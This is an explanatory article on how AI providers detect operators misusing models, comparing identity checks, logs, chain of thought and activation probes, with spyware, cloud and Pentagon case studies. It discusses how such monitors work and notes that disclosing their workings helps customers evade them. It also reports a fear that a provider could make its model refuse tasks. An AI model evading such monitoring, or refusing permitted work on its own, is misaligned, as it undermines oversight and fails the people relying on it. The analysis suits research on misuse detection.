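# Whether a model's internal reasoning helps detect misuse by its operators

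## Operators, misuse and the signals a provider can watch

AI companies sell access to large language models, programs that produce text and computer code in reply to text, and some customers use that access to do harm. To detect this misuse, a company can look at who the customer is, how the account behaves, and what text goes in and out. It can also look at the model's internal reasoning. This term covers both the reasoning that many models write out before they answer and the numbers that a model computes at every step, which nobody normally sees. How much either adds to the older methods is an open question. It is hardest to answer when the misuse comes from a business, contractor or government agency that runs the model for its own purposes, rather than from a member of the public using a chat window.

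### Providers, operators and users

The provider is the company that supplies the model and could monitor its use. The operator is the party that deploys or directs the model. The end user is whoever uses what the operator has built.

The word "operator" comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, operators are the companies and individuals who reach Claude through its programming interface (API), usually to build a product. They write the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins. They often don't watch the conversation, and some run automated pipelines with no human user. Whether someone is an operator depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls them "developers" in its equivalent document,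 the *Model Spec* (2025).

The operator and the user can be the same person, as when a developer builds an app on Claude and is the only one who uses it. They can also be different parties. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company had disrupted, describes a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, who used Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360. It monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks. Here the provider was Anthropic, the operator was the consultant, and the end user was Mali's state intelligence service. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, but the consultant designed the platform to bypass that requirement and give agency staff a dossier on any phone number.

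### Why the same request can be lawful or abusive

Misuse is use that violates the law, the provider's usage policy or the rights of the people affected. Whether a use counts as misuse often depends on facts that are not in the conversation.

Suppose a customer uploads three months of location records for one phone and asks the model to work out where the phone's owner sleeps, works and meets other people. A defence lawyer might send this request with the client's consent, to support an alibi. A contractor for a security service might send the same words about a journalist who has not consented. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits customers from tracking a person's location, communications or associations without that person's consent, even by analysing data that someone collected earlier, but allows analysis that the person has agreed to. The same text is therefore allowed from the lawyer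 and prohibited from the contractor.

The missing facts include legal authority and what happens to the output afterwards, as well as consent. Customers may not break into a computer system unless its owner has authorised the test, and Anthropic may agree different restrictions with a government customer to fit that customer's legal powers. The policy also rules out compiling a dossier on someone in order to harass or surveil them, but that purpose may become clear only after the dossier has left the provider's servers.

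An operator can supply the missing facts, truthfully or not. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude typically cannot verify what operators and users say about themselves. It still wants Claude to follow unusual operator instructions when a legitimate business reason is plausible, but to give operators less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. A dishonest operator has more room to deceive than a dishonest user, because the operator can describe an entire law firm or hospital in the system prompt before the first request arrives. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that a safety system that judges content alone will hold back legitimate users and let some harmful requests through, wherever it draws the line, and that context inferred from the content is easy to fake. It proposes getting the context from another source, such as a check on the customer's institution.

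Sometimes, though, the content of a request is enough to act on. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and to choose the answer that is best across all of them. If the message asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas, most of the senders are curious or careful, so Claude should probably answer. But some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline on content alone, even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to hurt people. Content is not enough in the phone records case, because the problem there is to tell one sender from another. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor titled a newsletter post on this subject "AI safety is not a model property". The reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues more modestly that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. Safeguards against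 surveillance by an operator with a plausible cover story belong mostly in the setting.

### Identity, account behaviour and text

**Identity checks**, or KYC (for "know your customer", a term from banking), establish who a customer is and what they say they intend to do. The provider can run them before granting access and repeat them later. Anthropic uses verification programmes to adjust its safeguards for customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Such checks usually cover only the direct customer. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that operators attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable code for the end user, scrambled to hide their name or email address, and only the operator knows whom it represents. In the Malian case, a check on the subscriber might not have revealed the intelligence service. An account can also be stolen after its owner has been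 verified. Anthropic describes criminals who stole an API key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Usage monitoring tracks **account behaviour**, meaning how much an account does, when, with which tools, and which other accounts it resembles. In one China-based operation, Anthropic tied a second group of accounts to the same actor through shared infrastructure. Those accounts processed 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day, and Anthropic's analysts took the steady volume as a sign that an office was doing the work. Providers hold this information because they need much of it to run and bill the service. OpenAI classes account information, usage statistics and billing records as system data, separate from customer content, so a customer who keeps content out of the logs still leaves records of account activity. These records take time to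 accumulate, and a steady volume of work does little to distinguish a propaganda bureau from a news agency.

**Logged text** is the record of prompts, answers and actions. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These may include prompts, responses and the results of text classifiers, which are separate models that read and judge the text. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs. Under the strictest option, zero data retention, OpenAI keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026).

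Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires business customers who previously had zero retention to accept 30 days of it to use the company's strongest models, starting on 9 June 2026. No employee can read the retained conversations by default. Human review happens through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag. For customers who buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained text stays in Amazon's or Google's cloud. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under these terms as of November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2. Some eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention for a limited time.

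A classifier can score each exchange as it passes and then discard it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI run automated checks even on customers with zero retention. Without a log, though, they can't compare one exchange with another, so both have designed systems that keep a log but hide it from their own staff. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a version in which the record can sit in the customer's own cloud account and automated flags go to the customer's own reviewers. OpenAI's counterpart sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. These designs suit a bank that worries about a stolen password or a rogue employee, but if the operator itself is misusing the model, the operator holds the full record.

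**Chain of thought** is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, and it can show how the model has interpreted a task. For instance, the reasoning might include a remark that the names in a spreadsheet all seem to belong to opposition politicians, while the answer contains only the requested code. The model generates this text on the servers of the provider or a cloud partner before the customer has the answer, and a classifier can screen it like any other text. It is available only when the model reasons in writing, and it may not fully explain how the model reached its answer.

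### Activations, probes and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. Each layer in a stack then recalculates every token's list using the lists of the tokens before it, so the numbers for "bank" come out differently after "river" than after "savings". These numbers are called activations. The model uses the final layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next. Because each token has new activations, a detector can score an answer while the model is still producing it, as the detectors in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) do.

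A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one that detects harmful requests, for example, developers run harmful and harmless requests through the model and record the activations for each as a list of numbers. They fit a weight to each number in the list. To score a new request, the simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. A high total means the activations resemble those of the harmful examples.

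The main attraction of probes is that they need little extra computation. Separate text classifiers are now standard for the most capable models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), but they can add considerable delay and computation. A probe reuses numbers the model has already computed. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) got results comparable to those of medium-sized language models with about a millionth of the computation. They suggest using probes as the first stage of a cascade, where they screen everything and pass suspicious items to a detector that uses more computation.

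Researchers choose in advance what a probe detects, but with a sparse autoencoder they find patterns first and interpret them afterwards. The autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a catalogue of many thousands. Each pattern, called a feature, is a direction in the activations. Researchers look at the texts in which a feature is strong and try to name what those texts have in common. One feature might correspond to forged documents and another to French verse. Often the concept has an obvious name, though sometimes nobody can find one.

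Whoever runs a model can access its activations, normally only while it is running. OpenAI may keep some related internal numbers, called key/value tensors, in encrypted form for up to 24 hours, but it does so to avoid repeating work on similar prompts. If an operator runs a model on its own machines, the provider receives neither activations nor text. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reported that Lakana 360 could also run on local models on the operator's premises. A model computes its activations from the text it receives, so they can reflect a false claim of consent as easily as a true one. How much activations can reveal beyond the text is disputed.

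| Signal | What it measures | Who holds the data | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Who the direct customer is and what they say they intend | Provider or reseller | Before access, and at later checks |
| Account behaviour | Volume, timing, tools, links to other accounts | Provider, sometimes a cloud partner | During use; stronger as history builds up |
| Logged text | What the customer asked and what the model produced | Provider, cloud partner or the customer itself | Typically 30 days; not at all under zero retention |
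| Chain of thought | How the model construed the task, as far as it wrote this down | Whoever runs the model | Before the answer, if the model reasons in writing |
| Activations | Properties of the text as the model represents them | Whoever runs the model | While the model runs, unless someone stores them |

### Why most flags are false

Serious misuse is rare, which limits every detector, whichever signal it uses. Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.05% of the rest (the false positive rate). It raises 90 correct flags and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

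People who see "0.05%" tend to expect the reverse, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied it to computer intrusion detection in 2000, and Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field still has no clear idea of how low a false alarm rate must be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that produced far more false positives than its makers expected when they tried it on live data from many clients. They traced the excess to the base rate. The paper warns that tuning such a detector to raise fewer false alarms risks making it miss more real attacks.

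The invented rate of 0.05% is also generous. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that HERALD, a detector that reads a model's internal states, wrongly flagged an average of 1.1% to 1.4% of harmless prompts, depending on the model. It wrongly flagged no coding or mathematics problems, but flagged roughly 3% to 6% of prompts from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Rates on customer traffic may differ from those on benchmarks, but at these average rates the provider in the example would have well over 100,000 false flags alongside its 90 real ones.

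If a provider counts flags by account, a real offender's flags will pile up, but so can a legitimate customer's, because false flags are not spread randomly across customers. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A firm that tests its clients' security sends prompts like that all day. At those rates, 1,000 of them would produce about 300 to 400 flags, and the firm's account could look just like that of a group of attackers.

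A second stage of review helps much more. If a slower reviewer in the invented example keeps 90% of the real flags and wrongly keeps 1% of the false ones, 81 real and about 50 false flags remain, so most of the remaining flags are real. This assumes the reviewer does not repeat the detector's mistakes. A reviewer who has only the same text may well repeat them, and may believe the same cover story.

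A flag usually starts an investigation rather than settling it. Anthropic tells customers that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. When OpenAI checks for hazardous requests to GPT-5, it warns an organisation only after that organisation has repeatedly reached high risk levels, and it usually waits another seven days before cutting off access. For the customer with the phone records, the investigator would need to see a signed consent form or a court order, and neither the prompt nor the activations contain one.

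## Spyware vendors: customer vetting and audit logs

Companies sell commercial spyware to police forces and intelligence agencies for breaking into phones. Because the software has no chain of thought or activations to inspect, a vendor that wants to know whether a customer is spying on a journalist can only go by what it learned about the customer before the sale, what the contract allows and what the system records. Spyware is therefore a good test of how well these methods work alone when the operator is a state agency.

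Agencies buy spyware because most messaging apps encrypt messages in transit. Spyware reads the messages on the phone, where they are in plain text, so the company that runs the app cannot see what the agency took. Spyware vendors say they cannot see it either.

### NSO Group and Pegasus

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, which can copy a phone's messages and files and turn on its microphone. The company says it sells only to government intelligence agencies and law enforcement (Rijtano, *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, 2026). It vets each agency first, and Israel's defence ministry has to license the export. According to NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (June 2021), the company limits customers to a "prescribed target scope" and reserves the right to end their access completely. The report also acknowledges that NSO wanted to improve its vetting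 and investigations.

Vendors vet a country and an agency before any targeting begins, and a customer that passes can still misuse the tool. Poland is a democracy and an EU member, but its Central Anti-Corruption Bureau requested Pegasus surveillance of Krzysztof Brejza while he was running the opposition's election campaign. Brejza told Rijtano that the attackers obtained 85,000 messages covering ten years, and that state television broadcast altered versions of them.

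After a sale, NSO relies heavily on other people to tell it about misuse. It carried out 12 investigations and preliminary reviews in 2020, and The Jerusalem Post reported that all but one followed reports from whistleblowers, the media or campaign groups. NSO dropped five clients between 2016 and mid-2021, which it said cost it $100 million. *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* reports that NSO suspended or terminated six more government customers in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 NSO opened three investigations, cut ties with one customer, and required another to accept human rights training and monitoring of its activities. It also turned down more than $20 million of new business that year over human rights concerns. NSO did not name the customers, so outsiders cannot check whether it dropped the right ones.

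Secrecy also hinders complaints from victims. When Human Rights Watch asked about the hacking of its employee Lama Fakih, NSO's head of compliance replied that the company had seen no evidence that an existing customer had targeted her number. Human Rights Watch (2022) pointed out that a former customer could have done it, and that NSO does not publish a list of customers it has dropped. NSO might also have had incomplete information, because its investigations depend on the client's cooperation. Amnesty International (2021) could not establish how NSO's investigations worked, or what the company would accept as a "well-founded report" of misuse.

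Outsiders produced most of the public evidence. In May 2019 WhatsApp detected an attack through its own service on about 1,400 devices. Its head, Will Cathcart, said the targets included more than 100 human rights defenders and journalists, according to AFP's *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage* (2019). Two years later a group of more than 80 journalists investigated a leaked list of over 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's clients had selected for surveillance. A number's presence on the list does not prove that the phone was hacked, so Amnesty's Security Lab examined phones for traces of hacking.

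One of the phones belonged to Hatice Cengiz, the fiancée of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The lab found that someone had hacked it a few days after his death. Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group* reports this alongside a letter in which NSO denied that its technology had been used to monitor Khashoggi or the family members named in the journalists' inquiry. The Wire, an Indian news site, asked how NSO could know. To rule out a number, the company would presumably have to search every customer's logs, yet it implied that it could do this in less than a day.

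### What the WhatsApp case established

WhatsApp sued NSO in California in October 2019. The court ruled for WhatsApp in late 2024, and a jury awarded damages in 2025. In October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users but cut the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. In December she refused to suspend the ban while NSO appealed, and *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) gives the final judgment as $4,447,190. NSO is contesting liability, the ban and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). NSO was still filing briefs in August 2026, according to MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026).

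In June 2026 WhatsApp asked the judge to hold NSO in contempt, arguing that it had violated the ban. Its evidence was a statement by a Meta security engineer, who had found 23 new accounts that resembled earlier NSO test accounts in how they were registered, what devices they used and which NSO-controlled infrastructure they connected to. This is the kind of account behaviour described in the previous section, but here the company whose service NSO had exploited observed it.

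On 16 October 2026, Judge Hamilton rejected WhatsApp's request to hold the spyware maker NSO in contempt. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) quotes her view that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by limiting the detail in its evidence. WhatsApp had withheld its methods because spyware companies could use them to avoid detection. Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason.

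Spyware victims have won less in court than WhatsApp has. Journalists at the Salvadoran outlet El Faro wanted a court to make NSO name the client that used Pegasus to attack their phones at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021. A California judge dismissed their suit on 30 September 2026 because they had not shown that the court had jurisdiction (Smalley, *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*, 2026).

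### How the Graphite case in Italy came to light

Paragon Solutions, another Israeli company, makes the spyware Graphite. Most public information about how its controls work comes from COPASIR's *Relazione sull'utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite»* (2025), a report by the Italian parliament's intelligence oversight committee. Paragon told the committee that its only Italian customers were the foreign intelligence agency, AISE, and the domestic one, AISI. Paragon sells only to public bodies in states it judges able to guarantee human rights. Its contract with AISE prohibits use against journalists and human rights activists, and its terms with AISI were similar.

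WhatsApp noticed suspicious activity in October 2024. The attacker would add the target to a WhatsApp group and send a PDF file. The phone automatically generated a preview of the file, which ran the malicious code without the owner tapping anything. WhatsApp identified the flaw on 11 December and fixed it six days later. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had used a tip about a single piece of Paragon's infrastructure to work out how to recognise more of it around the world.

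On 31 January 2025 WhatsApp notified the people it believed Paragon's customers had targeted. It contacted about 90 people worldwide, according to VOI's *Italian Parliament Member Demands Government Explanation Regarding Spyware Scandal*, and seven had Italian numbers. Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, said publicly that day that he had received a notice. The press soon named others, including Luca Casarini of the sea-rescue group Mediterranea Saving Humans and his fellow activist Giuseppe Caccia. Citizen Lab then examined Casarini's and Caccia's phones and confirmed both had been infected.

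Apple sent a separate set of warnings on 29 April. Two of the recipients were journalists who let Citizen Lab analyse their phones, and one of them, Ciro Pellegrino, also worked for Fanpage. Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* calls the result the first forensic confirmation of Paragon's spyware on iPhones. Nothing in COPASIR's chronology suggests that Paragon or either agency had raised a concern before WhatsApp sent its notices.

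### The logs and who could read them

Agency staff sign in to Graphite with a username and password, and each use is recorded in both a database of material taken from the target's phone and an audit register, which are kept on the customer's servers. The register lists every operation and every access to the system, including access by Paragon's technicians. COPASIR reports that the customer can delete captured material from the database but cannot delete entries from the register. However, COPASIR also complains in its conclusions that agencies using such tools cannot delete captured data without the vendor's help, so it is somewhat unclear whether customers can do this on their own.

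On 7 May 2025 members of the committee visited both agencies and searched the database and the register for Cancellato's number, but did not find it. They also checked the authorisation files at the department that oversees the agencies and at the Rome prosecutor general's office, and found no request to monitor him. The committee concluded that the Italian services had not used Graphite on him. It confirmed that the services had put Casarini and Caccia under surveillance, and found this lawful.

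Osservatorio Nessuno (2025) disputes how much the search of the register proves. It argues that someone who controls the server could alter the underlying data even without a delete button, and that the agencies had more than three months' notice. Only an independent forensic examination could settle whether the log was intact. The authorisation files provide some corroboration because the agencies did not control the prosecutor's copies, but an agency that spied on someone without permission would have left no such file.

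Even an intact log would have covered only Italy's own agencies. Paragon had government customers in many countries, and its contracts did not stop them from targeting Italian numbers. A foreign customer could therefore have hacked Cancellato's phone even though the search in Rome found nothing. To find out, someone would have had to search the registers of all Paragon's customers, which no Italian committee could do.

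The contract prohibited using Graphite against human rights activists, and Casarini is one. But the committee heard that the agencies had kept to the contract because they had monitored him and Caccia over suspected links to irregular immigration, not as activists. Even a perfect log would not resolve this disagreement, since both sides accept that the surveillance took place. COPASIR also says that the operation ended in May 2024 but dates the authorisation to use Graphite in it to 5 September 2024, and does not explain the discrepancy.

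### Who ended the contract

Accounts differ on how the relationship ended. On 6 February 2025, *Haaretz* and *The Guardian* reported that Paragon had cut Italy off. The government told parliament on 12 February that nobody had terminated any contract. Two days later, according to COPASIR, Paragon and the two agencies agreed to stop using Graphite on new targets until the inquiries were over. During their visits in May, the committee's members learned of a decision to end the contract altogether.

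After the committee published its report in June, Paragon gave *Haaretz* another version, saying it had offered Italy a technical way to determine whether anyone had used Graphite against Cancellato and had ended the contracts because Italy declined. *Paragon says it canceled contracts with Italy* reports that government sources told the news agency ANSA the decision to end the contracts was mutual. The sources said the department overseeing the agencies had refused Paragon's help with the logs because it would have exposed confidential information. COPASIR responded by reserving the right to release the transcript of its classified hearing with Paragon, according to Decode39.

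Paragon had an obvious interest in looking strict, and the Italian government in looking cooperative, but in both accounts Paragon offered to check the logs and Italy refused. Paragon could examine the logs only with the customer's permission, and if the customer refused, its only remaining sanction was to stop the service.

Italian prosecutors are investigating the alleged surveillance of Cancellato, Pellegrino and others. By June 2026, Paragon had still not answered the requests they sent through Israel (Violante, 2026, *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana*). COPASIR's later annual report, available from Italy's Chamber of Deputies, describes further questions about other journalists and some well-known figures in finance. The government replied that the intelligence services had acted within the law.

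Forensic analysis continues to uncover new cases. In November 2026 analysts found advanced spyware on the phone of Giorgia Linardi, spokesperson for the sea-rescue group Sea-Watch. Biselli reported in *Der Angriff auf uns ist Teil eines Angriffs auf die Demokratie* (2026) that it was apparently not one of the products already known from attacks on sea-rescue activists. Sea-Watch is filing a criminal complaint.

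COPASIR has asked parliament to consider restricting the notices that messaging companies send to surveillance targets, because they may expose lawful intelligence operations. It suggests that a public body could check whether the surveillance is legitimate before the company tells the target. This would protect genuine investigations, but it would also give the state a say over the kind of notice that brought the Italian case to light.

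### Could the vendors have watched?

Both vendors answer criticism by saying they do not see what their customers do. Paragon's representatives told COPASIR that the company plays no part in how customers use Graphite and does not know whom they target. NSO has said much the same about Pegasus, adding that customers must hand over information when NSO investigates them.

There are good reasons for this arrangement. Few intelligence agencies would buy a tool that let a foreign company see their suspects, and a vendor with access to every customer's operations would be a valuable target for spies. COPASIR saw the vendor's lack of access as a safeguard, and sought assurances that Paragon could not read the contents of Italian operations.

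NSO imposed monitoring on a customer in 2024, so it must have some way to do this when the customer has no choice. In court filings that became public in November 2024, WhatsApp cited testimony from NSO's staff to argue that customers only had to enter a phone number, and NSO's system then installed Pegasus and extracted the data. Running the system makes it harder to argue that NSO only sells the software, though it does not mean that anyone at NSO looks at who the targets are.

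Vendors can also enforce some limits without seeing any targets. Paragon makes numbers from certain countries off limits, and software can apply such a rule automatically because the country code is part of the number. A rule against targeting journalists is much harder to automate, because a phone number does not reveal its owner's profession. A vendor could still keep a copy of the audit register beyond the customer's reach, perhaps encrypted so that opening it required a court's approval. That would have answered most of Osservatorio Nessuno's objection without letting the vendor watch live operations. The vendors' reply accurately describes how they chose to build and sell their products, but it does not show that they had no alternative.

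### What carries over to AI providers

The main difference is that a hosted model's prompts and answers pass through the provider's or a cloud partner's servers. A provider that keeps a log can search it for one name across many customers without asking each for permission. Anthropic might notice even a developer who uses Claude to build surveillance tools. This advantage shrinks under zero retention. If the log is in the customer's own cloud account, the provider is in much the same position as Paragon and has to ask the suspect for the evidence.

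Customer vetting has the same limits for AI companies as for spyware vendors. Italy's intelligence agencies are real, belong to a democracy and work under a system of legal authorisation, so an identity check for access to an AI model would probably approve them too. The dispute over Casarini could also arise with an AI model. An agency could describe him as a suspected people smuggler when asking the model to map his contacts. As with a false claim of consent, neither the text nor the activations would settle whether the description was honest.

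Outsiders were mainly responsible for exposing the spyware cases, but they are much less likely to discover misuse of an AI model. Spyware has to reach a phone, where it can leave traces, and it may pass through the systems of a company such as WhatsApp that has its own reasons to investigate. If an agency asks a model to analyse phone records it already holds, nothing reaches anyone's phone, so Citizen Lab has no infection to find and Apple has no attack to warn about. Unless someone inside the agency speaks up, the AI provider may be the only other party able to notice, which makes its monitoring more important than a spyware vendor's. Hacking with a model's help is an exception, because the victim's systems may still record the attack.

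The contempt ruling points to a problem that AI providers could face even when their detection works. A company can usually close an account without disclosing its evidence. But to persuade a court that a customer broke the rules, it may have to explain how it knows, and a customer who learns how a text classifier or a probe works is more likely to evade it.

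## Cloud and classified deployments where the provider cannot read the content

A provider that hosts a customer's work can see more of what the customer does than spyware vendors say they can, but a privacy promise, a contract or a security classification can block most of that view. Microsoft faced this problem with an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI faced it with the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War.

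### The phone calls on Microsoft's servers

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, comparable to the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The three outlets relied on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked Microsoft documents.

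According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. In late 2021 the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and engineers from both organisations then designed a separate area of Azure for the unit. Leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal to about 200 million hours of audio. Other army units also used Azure, so the journalists could not tell how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200. A later Guardian report, republished by the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, put the recorded calls at up to 8,000 terabytes.

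Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several others said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The army denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data.

### What Microsoft's reviews found

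Microsoft had already completed one review in May 2025, after earlier reports about the war in Gaza. The company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. Microsoft (2025) announced that they had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It added that the review did not cover how customers use its software on their own servers or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds, because Microsoft cannot see either.

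The August story named a unit, a type of data and a country, which gave Microsoft something specific to check. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, reported the first results to staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). He said that the reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and that Microsoft had never opened the ministry's content. The records contained evidence that supported parts of the story, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith also credited The Guardian's sources, some of whom knew things that Microsoft could not find out without breaking its privacy commitments.

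Records like these can show that an intelligence agency stores an enormous amount of data, but not that the data consists of phone calls by people nobody suspects of anything. The journalists learned that from their sources. Some Microsoft employees may have known it too. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the purpose was fairly obvious because the unit had told Microsoft it had run out of server space for audio files. Microsoft later investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's activities, according to a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes summarised in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). The subsidiary's head left in May 2026.

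A probe would have missed the storage of the calls, because no model processes a file while it sits on a disk. The probe could have run when the unit reportedly used AI services to transcribe or translate the calls. But a detector trained to recognise harmful requests would probably have flagged few of them, because the abuse lies in collecting millions of calls, and a single call between two cousins about a wedding is harmless text.

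### What Microsoft switched off

Microsoft disabled some subscriptions used by one unit of Israel's defense ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Its cybersecurity work for Israel continued, and it still sells the ministry software, professional services, Azure, and AI services such as translation. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* complained that the company had not disclosed which services it had suspended and which remained active. A critic quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) said that most of the contract was intact.

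Microsoft also imposed the sanction late, about seven weeks after the story, and by then Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. According to Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, Israeli military officials said the unit had made backups before losing access and its operations had not suffered. Berger also warns that if such cut-offs become common, security agencies may stop relying on private companies, which would leave even fewer outsiders able to notice abuse.

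The inquiry ended on 4 June 2026, according to *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026). Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* left the findings unchanged and confirmed that neither Covington nor its technical advisers had read any of the ministry's content. The company promised stricter review before it signs national security contracts, closer oversight of employees' security clearances in some countries, regular policy reviews, more guidance for staff, and new ways for employees to report concerns, anonymously if they wish. These measures concern what Microsoft's own people know and do, and none adds technical monitoring of customers.

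### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Anthropic says it was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Its contracts prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the restrictions.

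The government held that it decides how to use the technology within the law, and that a supplier may not add its own limits. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the government rejected any restrictions on national security grounds. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that it also said it had no intention of using Claude for either disputed purpose. The government's position has a reasonable democratic argument behind it, since voters can remove a government but not a software company. Anthropic conceded part of that position in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), which accepts that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the department.

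Amodei objected that the law has not kept up with AI. US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a profile of anyone. Such analysis could be lawful and still violate Anthropic's terms, so even a monitor that detected it perfectly would not have resolved the two sides' disagreement.

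Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The department had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, a judge blocked one designation in March and set it aside on 27 August. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, which lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

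Anthropic did not publicly describe any technical system for detecting a breach of its two limits. Amodei's February statement presented them as contract terms. He added in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that they concerned broad areas of use and gave the company no part in operational decisions. In one incident, the department complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. If the reports are accurate, the company raised its concern by talking to the contractor, and none of these accounts mentions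 an alert from a monitor.

The department, by contrast, feared that Anthropic could change Claude to stop working on tasks the company disliked. Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using an old version forever. It held that the 2018 procurement law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, would have limited the law to deliberate subversion and deception, which would exclude a contractor that openly enforces restrictions.

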